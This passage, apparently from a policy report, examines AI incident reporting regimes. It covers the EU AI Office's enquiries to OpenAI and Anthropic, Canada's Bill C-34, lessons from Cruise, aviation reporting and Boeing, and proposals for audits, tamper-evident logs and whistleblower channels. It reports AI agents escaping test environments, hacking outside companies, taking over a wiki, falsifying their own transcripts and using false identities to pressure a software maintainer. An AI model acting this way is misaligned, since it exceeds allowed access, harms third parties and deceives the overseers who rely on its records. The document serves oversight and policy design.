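- Under Article 91 it can demand documents and other information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
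- Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself if the information isn't enough. It can appoint outside experts to do this and ask for access to the model, including its source code.
- Under Article 93 the Commission can tell a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

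Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He says in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance may hurt more than a one-off penalty. That seems right for a developer that earns its money from a few models.

### The investigation so far

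The AI Office sent its first information requests in late August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Many concerned copyright and training data. The requests on safety went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office used them to ask, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

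On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal questions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* distinguishes between a simple request and a formal decision, but the public did not know which the office had used. By mid-October, the office had not found any breach of the Act.

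The office asked OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions on November 6. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that it had asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the office received the companies' replies on November 24.

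Fischer and Presta, like Euronews, use the word "investigation", which is slightly premature in legal terms. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Four months is not slow for a regulator using new powers on a new kind of problem, but some campaigners wanted more urgency. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares before enforcement began that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The regulator has spent most of that time on letters.

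The choice of targets could also discourage reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, and both now expect formal proceedings. Bloomberg's account of the plans does not mention Google or Meta, although Virkkunen has cited incidents at both, according to Punto Informatico. There may be good reasons for this, such as the scale of the Hugging Face hack or the content of the companies' replies. Even so, another developer's lawyers might conclude that reporting an incident makes regulatory scrutiny more likely. The Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which protects a company from being fined just for reporting, but the company can still face questions about what it reported.

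### Can the AI Office find incidents that nobody reported?

Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the AI Office had received reports but did not have the overall picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

The November questions are a sensible response. A company asked to count its incidents has to include the ones it didn't report, and it can be fined for a false answer. California's reporting law gives its emergency office no comparable power. However, the company's answer depends on what it thinks the question covers. OpenAI has maintained that the wiki takeover was not a security incident. If the AI Office asked only about security incidents, OpenAI could leave out something similar and believe it had answered honestly. To find near misses, the AI Office has to ask about a wider class of events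 than the Act requires companies to report.

The company's records have the same weakness. Article 55 requires a developer to track serious incidents, so its log may omit events its staff classed as minor. The office could ask for the underlying material, but first it has to suspect there is something to look for. The Act's provisions on general-purpose models also don't mention surprise visits, which would let officials look through files the company hadn't selected.

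The AI Office can also get tips from insiders through an anonymous inbox for engineers, contractors and compliance staff, and can use it to ask them follow-up questions, Help Net Security reports. The inbox might have suited the OpenAI investigators who, according to Reuters, met resistance when they wanted to look more widely at incidents like the wiki. Using it requires no permission from the company, unlike talking to Apollo Research's team at OpenAI.

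Outsiders are less able to report problems. Companies that build products on another developer's model can complain about that developer, but they would rarely know what happened in a test. The general complaints tool doesn't cover model providers' duties, so an organisation hacked by a model it doesn't use has no dedicated channel, though it could presumably still write to the AI Office.

Staffing limits what the AI Office can check. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people and could interview company staff. The new staff can ask good questions and read the answers carefully, but Anthropic's search for further incidents alone covered about 481 million transcripts. The office will have to rely on companies to do most of the searching and then test whether they did it properly.

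### How independent is it?

The AI Office isn't fully protected from political direction. It is part of the Commission, which proposes EU laws and negotiates trade with the United States. A politician also announced the Office's requests. Soares reports that after the Commission said it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to add to the tension.

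No public evidence shows that this pressure has changed any decision about the AI companies. But if the proceedings are delayed until January or narrowed, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the reason was legal or diplomatic. A separate body would have less to lose from a trade dispute.

The office also has little to do with user referrals. Because the definition of a serious incident includes deaths that a model led to indirectly, a company might have to report a killing that its chatbot had encouraged. The office could then ask whether staff had foreseen the danger. But this would happen only after someone had died, and Article 55 has no rule on when a company should call the police.

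### What Canada's Bill C-34 would add

Bill C-34 focuses more directly on how companies handle their users. It would create a Digital Safety Commission and require companies to write digital safety plans explaining how they manage their services' risks. It also provides for record-keeping, access to data, audits and binding orders.

Regular records and audits would fill a gap in the European arrangement, because an auditor can find a bad decision that no one suspected. If the commission had existed in 2025 and audited how OpenAI handled violent users, a sample of the accounts that OpenAI had banned but not referred to the police might have included the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account. The auditor would then have seen that several staff wanted to tell the police, and could have asked why the company decided not to.

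This would work only if companies had to record decisions *not* to refer someone. An auditor who saw only a log of police referrals would miss those cases, which matter most here. Owen's proposal would meet this requirement, because companies would tell a regulator when they flagged something and chose not to act.

A yearly audit could also easily have come too late, since the attack happened eight months after OpenAI banned the account. Audits are better for correcting a threshold that is wrong across hundreds of cases than for catching one dangerous person.

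The bill would not require chatbot companies to report users to the police. Companies would still set their own threshold for doing so, though the commission could issue guidance on when they should.

Guidance could still have a lot of influence. The bill includes a due-diligence defence, so a company can escape liability by showing that it took reasonable care. If a company's duties under the bill extend to violent users, following the commission's guidance would be the obvious way to show this, and a company that ignored it would need a good explanation. The guidance might then become the threshold that everyone uses, even though no law requires it. That threshold would be easier to correct than one set by statute, and the commission, rather than Parliament, would have chosen between more missed cases and more false alarms.

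The penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, and up to C$20 million or 5% for offences, are large enough for companies to care. Both percentages exceed the fixed sums for any company with global revenue above C$400 million. The due-diligence defence should make companies less tempted to refer everybody, though how much less depends on what the commission regards as reasonable care.

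### Doubts about the bill

Geist criticizes the bill for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations, and this affects nearly everything described above. For example, an audit would reveal little if the regulations let companies keep records with little detail. Until the regulations exist, nobody can say with confidence whether the commission would see a case like the one in June 2025.

Civil liberties advocates have raised concerns about the commission's independence and the bill's effect on freedom of expression. A commission with access to data about private conversations, and a say in when companies call the police, could influence what people dare to type. A government that could pressure the commission could push companies to treat angry political talk as a danger. Strong protection from ministerial interference would make this abuse harder, but it would not remove the risk to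 expression.

The bill is also poorly suited to model incidents because it regulates services that people use. An unreleased model that hacked another company during a test would probably fall outside it. Canada would still depend on American companies, or on what other governments chose to share, to learn about an incident like the one involving Hugging Face.

The bill was still in committee in early December 2026. Even if it became law at the start of 2027, the commission would not begin work until mid-2028, because setting it up is expected to take 18 months.

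### The two bodies compared

| | EU AI Office | Canada's Digital Safety Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Enforcing since August 2, 2026 | Proposed; bill in committee |
| What triggers a report | A serious incident, which the Commission takes to include serious cybersecurity breaches | No duty to report users to the police; the commission could issue guidance |
| Can it see cases that a company did not report? | Yes, if it knows what to ask for or an insider tells it; no routine access | Possibly, through records, data access and audits, depending on the regulations |
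| What can it do about them? | Demand information and evaluate the model; the Commission can order changes and fine up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Issue orders; penalties up to C$10 million or 3% of revenue, or C$20 million or 5% for offences, subject to a due-diligence defence |
| Sources | AI Act; Herbosch; Mondaq; Help Net Security | Bill C-34; Kaur; Mondaq; Geist |

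## What happened when other industries were made to report safety failures?

The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers for only four months and Canada's commission does not exist yet, so neither has much of a record. American transport regulators have a longer one. They have required robotaxi companies to report crashes, invited pilots to report their own mistakes, and let Boeing's employees do much of the government's checking on a new airliner.

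### The crash order for automated vehicles

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, ordered a list of companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving vehicles or cars with driver assistance that can steer and brake while a human supervises. Until then, prompt crash notices had been limited and varied by manufacturer, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). Existing law already let the agency demand reports from anyone, so it didn't need a new statute.

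Under the current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has five days to report a crash if any of these happened:

- someone died or went to hospital for treatment
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, a cyclist or another person outside a car
- an air bag went off
- a tow truck took a vehicle away, if the crash involved a self-driving vehicle

Companies list smaller crashes involving self-driving vehicles in a monthly report if they expect the damage to exceed $1,000, and in some cases even if they don't.

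The order applies if the automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company can't avoid reporting because the software handed back control just before impact. The deadline runs from when the company first hears of an alleged crash, even if it hears from a news story or a lawsuit and hasn't verified the facts. It must send what it has and correct it later. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would not have been allowed to wait a month before telling Australia about the Medicare breach.

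Near misses are outside the order, because a crash requires physical impact. NHTSA can investigate them if it learns of them some other way.

### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The car hit her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

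The fullest account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, so it had far better access to staff and messages than OpenAI has given its invited assessors. But it interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, also notes that GM was one of the firm's clients and that the report does not discuss GM's internal deliberations.

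By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees had been told about the dragging. Some of them briefed NHTSA at 10:30 a.m. They planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", but the connection was poor, the presenter paused at the moment of impact and did not resume, and nobody mentioned the dragging. As the meeting ended, NHTSA asked for the file. Cruise sent the video, which showed the dragging, at 1:40 p.m. and filed a written report that left it out at 2:37 p.m.

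A paralegal wrote Cruise's first report on the crash and says he did not know that the car had dragged the pedestrian. At least one of the lawyers who was supposed to approve the draft did know. Colleagues changed "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, but nobody discussed adding the car's second movement, when it dragged her. An update was due ten days after the crash. The paralegal asked around, heard of nothing new, and wrote that there were no updates. Cruise described the dragging only in its third report, in early November, after GM had pressed it to do so.

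Some employees argued that the report was only meant to notify NHTSA that a crash had occurred. This argument failed because the order required "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". It might have been stronger under California's AI law, which requires developers to provide only a short description of an incident.

It is less clear than the penalties suggest that Cruise meant to hide the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the whole video within hours and showed it to the city's police and fire departments, who noticed the dragging and asked about it. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the staff had intended to disclose it. But witnesses recalled a colleague saying "we dodged a bullet" after California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) did not raise the subject. Cruise later admitted to a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation,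 according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

### What it cost Cruise

The California DMV acted first, and three weeks after the crash it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) cites both the safety of the cars and misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country (Chapman, *NHTSA*, 2024).

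The fines against Cruise were small. NHTSA settled for $1.5 million almost a year after the crash, and federal prosecutors settled for $500,000 and three years of supervision that November. California's utilities commission had already fined Cruise $112,500, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024). The three fines total about $2.1 million. The injured woman's settlement was reportedly between $8 million and $12 million, and NHTSA's current maximum for a related series of violations is about $139 million.

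The suspension surely hurt Cruise more than the fines. The DMV could impose it because Cruise needed a permit to operate, and the DMV could withdraw that permit without first winning a case. American AI developers have no equivalent permit, although the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model.

NHTSA also used the settlement to get information it had lacked. Cruise had to report how many vehicles it was running and how many miles they drove, which lets officials calculate a crash rate. It had to summarise software changes, list traffic violations and meet the agency every quarter. Cruise also added detail to four other crash reports, which NHTSA would not have known needed correcting if it had looked only at the October crash.

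### How the order was relaxed

Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* reports that after the administration changed in 2025, NHTSA kept the order's structure but significantly eased some of the duties. Some people had expected the agency to repeal the order. The deadline for first reporting a serious crash went from one day, as it was when Cruise filed, to five. NHTSA's chief counsel said the changes would let companies "spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

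A longer deadline isn't necessarily worse, since a company with five days to write a report should make fewer mistakes than one with a few hours. But lack of time can't explain Cruise's second report, which repeated the omission a week later. By then, according to a timeline by Luu, who wrote detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, *Forbes* had published a story about the dragging. The problem was that Cruise gave the job to someone who did not know the facts and let him decide alone whether anything had changed.

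The amendment also shows how easily an agency can weaken a reporting duty it created by order. NHTSA can tighten the order just as quickly, which California can't do with its AI law, but companies will lobby more to weaken the order than to tighten it. The order lapses in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

### Pilots who report themselves

Aviation's confidential reporting system began with a near miss in the autumn of 1974. A crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and almost hit a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake at the same place and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board.

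NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, agreed to pay for a reporting system and asked NASA to run it because NASA had no part in enforcement. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Anybody can use it to report any safety concern, however minor.

Most reports come from the people doing the work. Of the 8,846 reports that arrived in February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695, private and other general aviation pilots 1,418, and flight attendants 1,302. Controllers, mechanics and dispatchers each sent about 230 to 270. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes NASA as a third party that receives these reports.

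People who report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System get two kinds of protection. NASA removes their names, returns the identifying strip of the form to them as proof that they reported, and destroys the original. A federal regulation quoted by NASA ASRS (2016) also bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for information on accidents and crimes.

The FAA may still find out about a violation in another way, such as from a controller. In that case it can make a finding against the pilot but will waive the fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions set out in NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

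1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
3. The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
4. The pilot sent the report within ten days.

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude doesn't know whether anyone noticed, so the protection from penalties that comes with reporting to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) gives them a reason to report the mistake. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. If someone reports one through the system, ASRS passes the report to the relevant agency with the person's name attached.

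### What 2.3 million reports can't measure

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually gets more than 10,000. More people fly, more of them know about the system, and reporting online is easier than posting a form, so the increase doesn't mean that flying has become 25 times more dangerous. In 2020 reports fell by 39%, from 107,879 to 65,656, presumably because the pandemic grounded much of the industry.

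Even a steady number of reports would be hard to interpret, because people choose whether to report. Someone who fears a penalty has more reason to report than someone who just saw something odd. Several people may describe the same event, and NASA's analysts combine those reports into one record. NASA ASRS's *ASRS Database Online* also warns that NASA does not verify the reports. Counts of AI incidents and police referrals should be read with the same caution.

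Measuring how many events go unreported requires a second source of data. Wei and Heim cite a study of wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft, which estimated that 91% of strikes were reported to the FAA. Most of those reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed.

The reports help show what can go wrong and why. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. In one case, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots could misread in bad weather. In another, the FAA found that two of its charts disagreed about a holding pattern and set a date to correct them. NASA can't order fixes, so the alerts work only if someone with authority acts on them. NASA also credits the reporting system with helping to shape several cockpit rules, but concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

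### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Federal law lets the FAA delegate certification, the work of confirming that an aircraft meets safety rules, to employees of the manufacturer. At Boeing, these employees belonged to an authorised unit and acted for the FAA when they checked a design, but Boeing paid them and decided their promotions. The practical justification is that the FAA has too few engineers to check everything and the company's engineers know the aircraft best.

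The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. A single faulty sensor could set it off. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The FAA specialists who were deciding what pilots should learn lacked important facts about MCAS. According to the statement of facts in Boeing's 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, one of the company's technical pilots learned in 2016 that the software could operate at much lower speeds than the specialists had been told. He and a colleague did not correct them. The specialists then removed MCAS from their report on pilot training, and the manuals for airline pilots did not explain it. Other Boeing employees had told a different group at the FAA that MCAS could operate at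 lower speeds.

The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, found similar failures among the employees acting for the FAA. Several knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic, but they did not tell the agency. The committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents in this role reported undue pressure.

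Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, of which only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. Most of the rest was compensation for airlines, and $500 million went to a fund for the victims' families. A jury acquitted the only Boeing employee prosecutors charged. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months, so losing permission to operate was a large part of the punishment, as it was for Cruise.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, still lets the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees but adds requirements. Manufacturers must give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without the pilot's input, and can be fined up to $1 million for a knowing violation. The FAA must approve the employees who do delegated work, assign its own advisers to them, and examine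 critical design features itself before delegating the related checks. The law also protects manufacturers' employees who report safety problems.

These changes did not quickly fix Boeing's culture. In February 2024, an expert panel required by Congress reported that some employees still hesitated to raise safety concerns because they feared retaliation.

The White House accord on AI resembles Boeing's old arrangement because the people who check a developer's controls will report to the developer's own board. Unlike them, Boeing's unit worked under federal authority and had a regulator to report to, but this did not stop members from keeping quiet.

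### The three cases compared

| | Cruise and the crash order | Aviation reporting system | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for reporting | Physical impact with damage or injury; faster reports for serious crashes | Any safety concern | Whatever the FAA needed to judge the design; Congress later spelled out more of it |
| Regulator's independent source | Video it requested; other agencies, the press and social media | Accident investigations and its own monitoring | The FAA's own review, but much of the checking was done by Boeing staff |
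| Sanction | About $2.1 million in fines; suspended permits | None for reporting; people who don't report can't get the waiver | Over $2.5 billion, mostly compensation; aircraft grounded |
| Result | Fuller reports and closer oversight of Cruise; a looser order in 2025 | More than 8,150 alerts; no measure of how often events occur | Duty to disclose safety-critical information; tighter control of delegation |
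| Sources | NHTSA; Cruise; SFist | NASA ASRS | Justice Department; House committee; 2020 Act |

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A car crash in the middle of San Francisco has witnesses. Police and firefighters reached the Cruise car within minutes, and the trail of blood on the road showed that the car had moved. When NHTSA opened its investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, it listed four incidents, two of which it knew about only from social media. By contrast, a model that breaks out of a test may leave no trace outside the developer's records. Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the Medicare breach when it happened.

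NHTSA also knew to ask for video, because it understood that the car had cameras and that 45 seconds of footage would show what happened. The equivalent for an AI agent might be thousands of transcripts, which take far longer to review and some of which the agent may have falsified, as OpenAI's agents did. An official who doesn't know that an incident has happened also has no reason to ask for them.

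A crash is also much easier to define than an AI incident. An air bag has either gone off or it hasn't, which leaves a company little room to dispute it. NASA's analysts sort reports into categories they have refined over decades. AI has no settled list of failure types, and Wei and Heim found that even the term AI "incident" had no agreed definition as of July 2025. OpenAI argued that its agents' takeover of a German wiki was not a security incident. That would have been hard to argue if the rule had named an observable event, such as an agent changing a website it had no instruction to use.

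Confidential reporting may be harder to copy in AI than its success in aviation suggests. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft to the same airports, so NASA can remove a pilot's name and publish the report without exposing anyone. But only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. A report that an unreleased model had escaped through a flaw in a package service would probably identify the developer, and perhaps the team, to anyone in the field. Aviation's system also offers leniency to pilots who report their own mistakes, whereas employees of AI companies would often be reporting a decision made by their employer, who could still fire them even if the government promised leniency.

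With few companies, there is also less to learn from pooling reports, but pooling can still help. A warning from one airline to another could have saved the passengers who died near Dulles. A small industry is also easier to inspect. The FAA can't put an inspector in every cockpit, but a regulator could plausibly keep a few people at each of the largest AI developers.

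## What would an independent regulator need in order to check company reports?

A regulator that sees only company reports can check their accuracy, but it can't find cases missing from them. NHTSA caught Cruise's omission because it already knew about the crash and asked for the video. Nobody outside OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach, so no official could have asked about it before the company's email arrived.

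*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that every reporting duty it examined requires one actor to report on what that actor controls, such as a developer reporting on its own model. None requires anyone to combine the reports or compare them across companies. Eight jurisdictions, including Canada, have no duty to report serious incidents involving general-purpose AI.

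To find cases missing from company reports, a regulator needs information from sources that companies don't control and the right to inspect files that companies didn't submit. It also needs staff who can understand those files and enough independence to act on them.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the research group in September 2026, covers much of this for model incidents. It points out that the public learned of the recent break-outs from independent researchers, AI firms, hacked companies and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It recommends:

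1. extending mandatory reporting to near misses
2. covering incidents that happen while a company is training a model, testing it or using it in-house
3. making an outside investigation compulsory when an incident or near miss is serious enough
4. making it easier to trace an agent to its developer, which the brief calls "agent attribution"
5. specifying what data developers must preserve
6. piloting safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly
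7. requiring developers to plan fixes, checking that they make them, and sharing the lessons across the industry

These seven recommendations address most of what went wrong in 2026, but none would let a regulator inspect cases that a company decided not to report. Without that power, the regulator would still depend on companies to apply the new threshold honestly.

### A threshold that doesn't wait for harm

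California's law did not cover the Hugging Face hack because most of its definitions require death or injury. The voluntary practices that American security agencies published in October contain a better starting point. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, they define a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight without being told to by an operator or an attacker. The Hugging Face hack, the Medicare breach and the takeover of the German wiki all seem to fit this definition.

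"Significant" still leaves room for argument. A legislature could narrow the term by listing observable events, such as an agent using login details that nobody gave it or reaching the internet from a sealed environment.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill by Congressman Nathaniel Moran, lists events that developers would have to report within seven days, such as a model trying to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Developers could file a first report and complete it later.

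The reporting duty also has to apply to whoever is running the model. Google's incidents happened at a contractor. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs, Eurasia Review reports. One agent tried to put malicious code into a real software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. Google did not know about Gemini's intrusions for two months. Requiring evaluators to notify the developer and the regulator at the same time would prevent another such delay.

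New York will receive some information about internal use even when nothing has gone wrong. Its RAISE Act requires large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and current guidance sets quarterly deadlines, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. An official who reads the summaries each quarter should at least notice when a company starts giving its agents more freedom.

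Even a good threshold for frontier developers would miss some dangers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. No developer monitors models that people run on their own computers, so the regulator would have to hear about such incidents from victims and security researchers.

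A threshold this low would produce a lot of reports, and most of them could wait. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. Minor near misses could go into a monthly list, as small robotaxi crashes do.

### Records that investigators can trust

If a developer deletes its logs after 30 days, an inspector who arrives in the third month can't check the logs from the first. The law should therefore require developers to keep, for a set period, the agents' transcripts and written reasoning, their messages to each other, logs of their outgoing connections, and records of what staff decided when an alert went off. The staff records are easy to overlook. Investigators studied over a thousand transcripts from OpenAI's agents, but the public still doesn't know why the staff on call on June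 27 advised letting the test continue.

OpenAI's agents had faked entries in some of those transcripts, so developers should also keep a copy where agents can't reach it. They could send the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code that no longer matches the logs if anyone changes them. The regulator could then detect tampering without holding any private data. The fingerprint would not show that the original logs were accurate or complete.

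Better records would also help identify whose AI system carried out an attack. When Hugging Face announced that an AI system had attacked it, the company did not know whose system it was. Agents could attach a signed label to their requests that names their developer. That works for well-behaved agents, but an escaped agent using stolen credentials may drop the label. Developers could more dependably record connections at the edge of their own networks, outside the agents' control. A victim could then give the regulator the times and addresses involved in an attack, and the regulator could ask each large developer to search for a match. In July, this would have taken a few phone calls. This method would not identify someone running a downloaded model at home.

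### Inspecting what the company did not report

To find missed cases, inspectors need a list of every case the company considered, with the decision and reasons for each. They can't read every file, so they have to sample, and they need the right to choose which files to open.

Take an illustration with invented numbers. A company has 100,000 cases that it reviewed and did not report. Inspectors open 600 at random and conclude that the company was right about all of them. If the true share of missed cases is p, the chance of drawing 600 cases without finding one is (1 − p)^600. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.5%:

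(1 − 0.005)^600 ≈ 0.05

If inspectors open 600 of 100,000 files and find no missed cases, they can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 0.5%. That still allows for up to 500 missed cases, any of which could be another Tumbler Ridge. To lower the limit to 50, inspectors would have to open about 6,000 files. At three hours per file, this would take ten people about a year, compared with one person for 600 files.

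Inspectors can find many more errors by concentrating on the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 cases have some warning sign, and these include 80 of the 100 cases the company missed.

| | Cases with a warning sign | All other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported cases | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Missed cases among them | 80 | 20 |
| Expected finds from 600 random files | About 0.5 | About 0.1 |
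| Expected finds from 500 files with a warning sign and 100 others | 20 | About 0.02 |

The random audit has a 55% chance of finding no missed cases. For the same amount of work, the targeted audit would find about 20, which is enough to see what kind of mistake the company keeps making.

Useful warning signs would include disagreement among staff, a manager or lawyer overruling a reviewer, a user banned for violence but not referred, and a test that continued after a security alert. The Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account had at least two of these.

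Targeting has drawbacks, though. A regulator that checked 100 of the other files and found nothing could still have missed almost 2,900 cases among the 98,000. Companies may also learn which labels attract inspectors and use them less. A sensible regulator would spend most of its audit time on risky cases, but also check a decent-sized random sample and change the targeting criteria from year to year.

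A sample of reviewed cases won't include any that the company never noticed, such as the attacker's second account. Inspectors would therefore also have to sample the raw logs and plant their own tests. They might open an account and pose as someone planning an attack, or stage a harmless escape from a sandbox, and see whether the company's systems flag it.

### Counting what nobody reported

Reports from other sources can help a regulator estimate how many incidents go unreported. Suppose a company reports 40 incidents in a year, while victims, researchers and staff separately report ten, five of which are also on the company's list. The company reported half of the incidents on the second list, so if the two lists are independent, it probably reported about half of all incidents, and the total is around 80. In practice, the most visible incidents would tend to appear on both lists, so the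 true total would probably be higher.

This only works if outsiders have somewhere to report. Wei and Heim recommend collecting reports from several kinds of people, and note that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. They also cite an emergency room study in which healthcare staff identified the most new incidents, but patients, families and hospital risk managers also contributed.

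Existing public databases of AI incidents contain too few incidents to serve as the second list. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022, according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*. The same article reports that OpenAI has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms.

*How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes giving state attorneys general a complaints line for ordinary users, which would add more reports. Frazier concedes that the people who use it may not be typical. They would also rarely know about a model escaping from an internal test, so for many model incidents the best source other than the company's reports would be its staff.

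### New York's channel for insiders

New York already gives those employees a way to reach the state without going through their employer. On September 17, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James urged workers who know about dangerous or possibly unlawful conduct in AI development to tell her office, according to Gurrieri's *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity* (2026). They can file a confidential complaint through a secure online portal.

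According to Mondaq, James can act on a tip under the RAISE Act (from January 2027), a state data security law, the federal law against computer hacking and the office's general civil powers. Mondaq also warns companies that punishing an employee who has complained, or might be about to, carries significant legal risk, and advises them to check that staff have a meaningful way to raise concerns internally. If fear of the portal led a company to improve its internal channels, that alone would be a good result.

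On November 17, James added a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that the unit will also lend technical expertise to investigations across the office, so an employee's tip should reach somebody who understands it. The unit appears to be the first state enforcement team to work only on AI, but it was still hiring lawyers in late November, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). It is too early to judge its results.

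The arrangement does not clearly cover near misses. James, as quoted in Our Town Downtown's *Prosecutors vs. AI*, asked for information about technologies "that are violating the law". An OpenAI employee who knew about the German wiki might reasonably have wondered whether it counted. A regulator with a low reporting threshold could invite tips about anything that meets it, even if nobody broke a law.

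Open channels also attract irrelevant and abusive submissions. In October 2025 the same office launched a portal for tips about federal immigration officers. Most of the submissions in one month were irrelevant, and many of those were racist abuse, according to Straight Arrow News' *NY AG Letitia James gets hundreds of taunts, racial slurs*. A portal for AI workers should attract fewer trolls, but someone would still have to read the submissions.

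Employees also need legal protection before they will use a channel like this. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) describes restrictive non-disclosure agreements and the risk that a company will claw back an employee's shares. Losing the shares could be worse than losing the job for someone whose savings are mostly company stock. The law should bar companies from enforcing these agreements or clawing back shares over reports made to the regulator. It should also cover contractors, whom California left out.

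### Independent investigators and verified repairs

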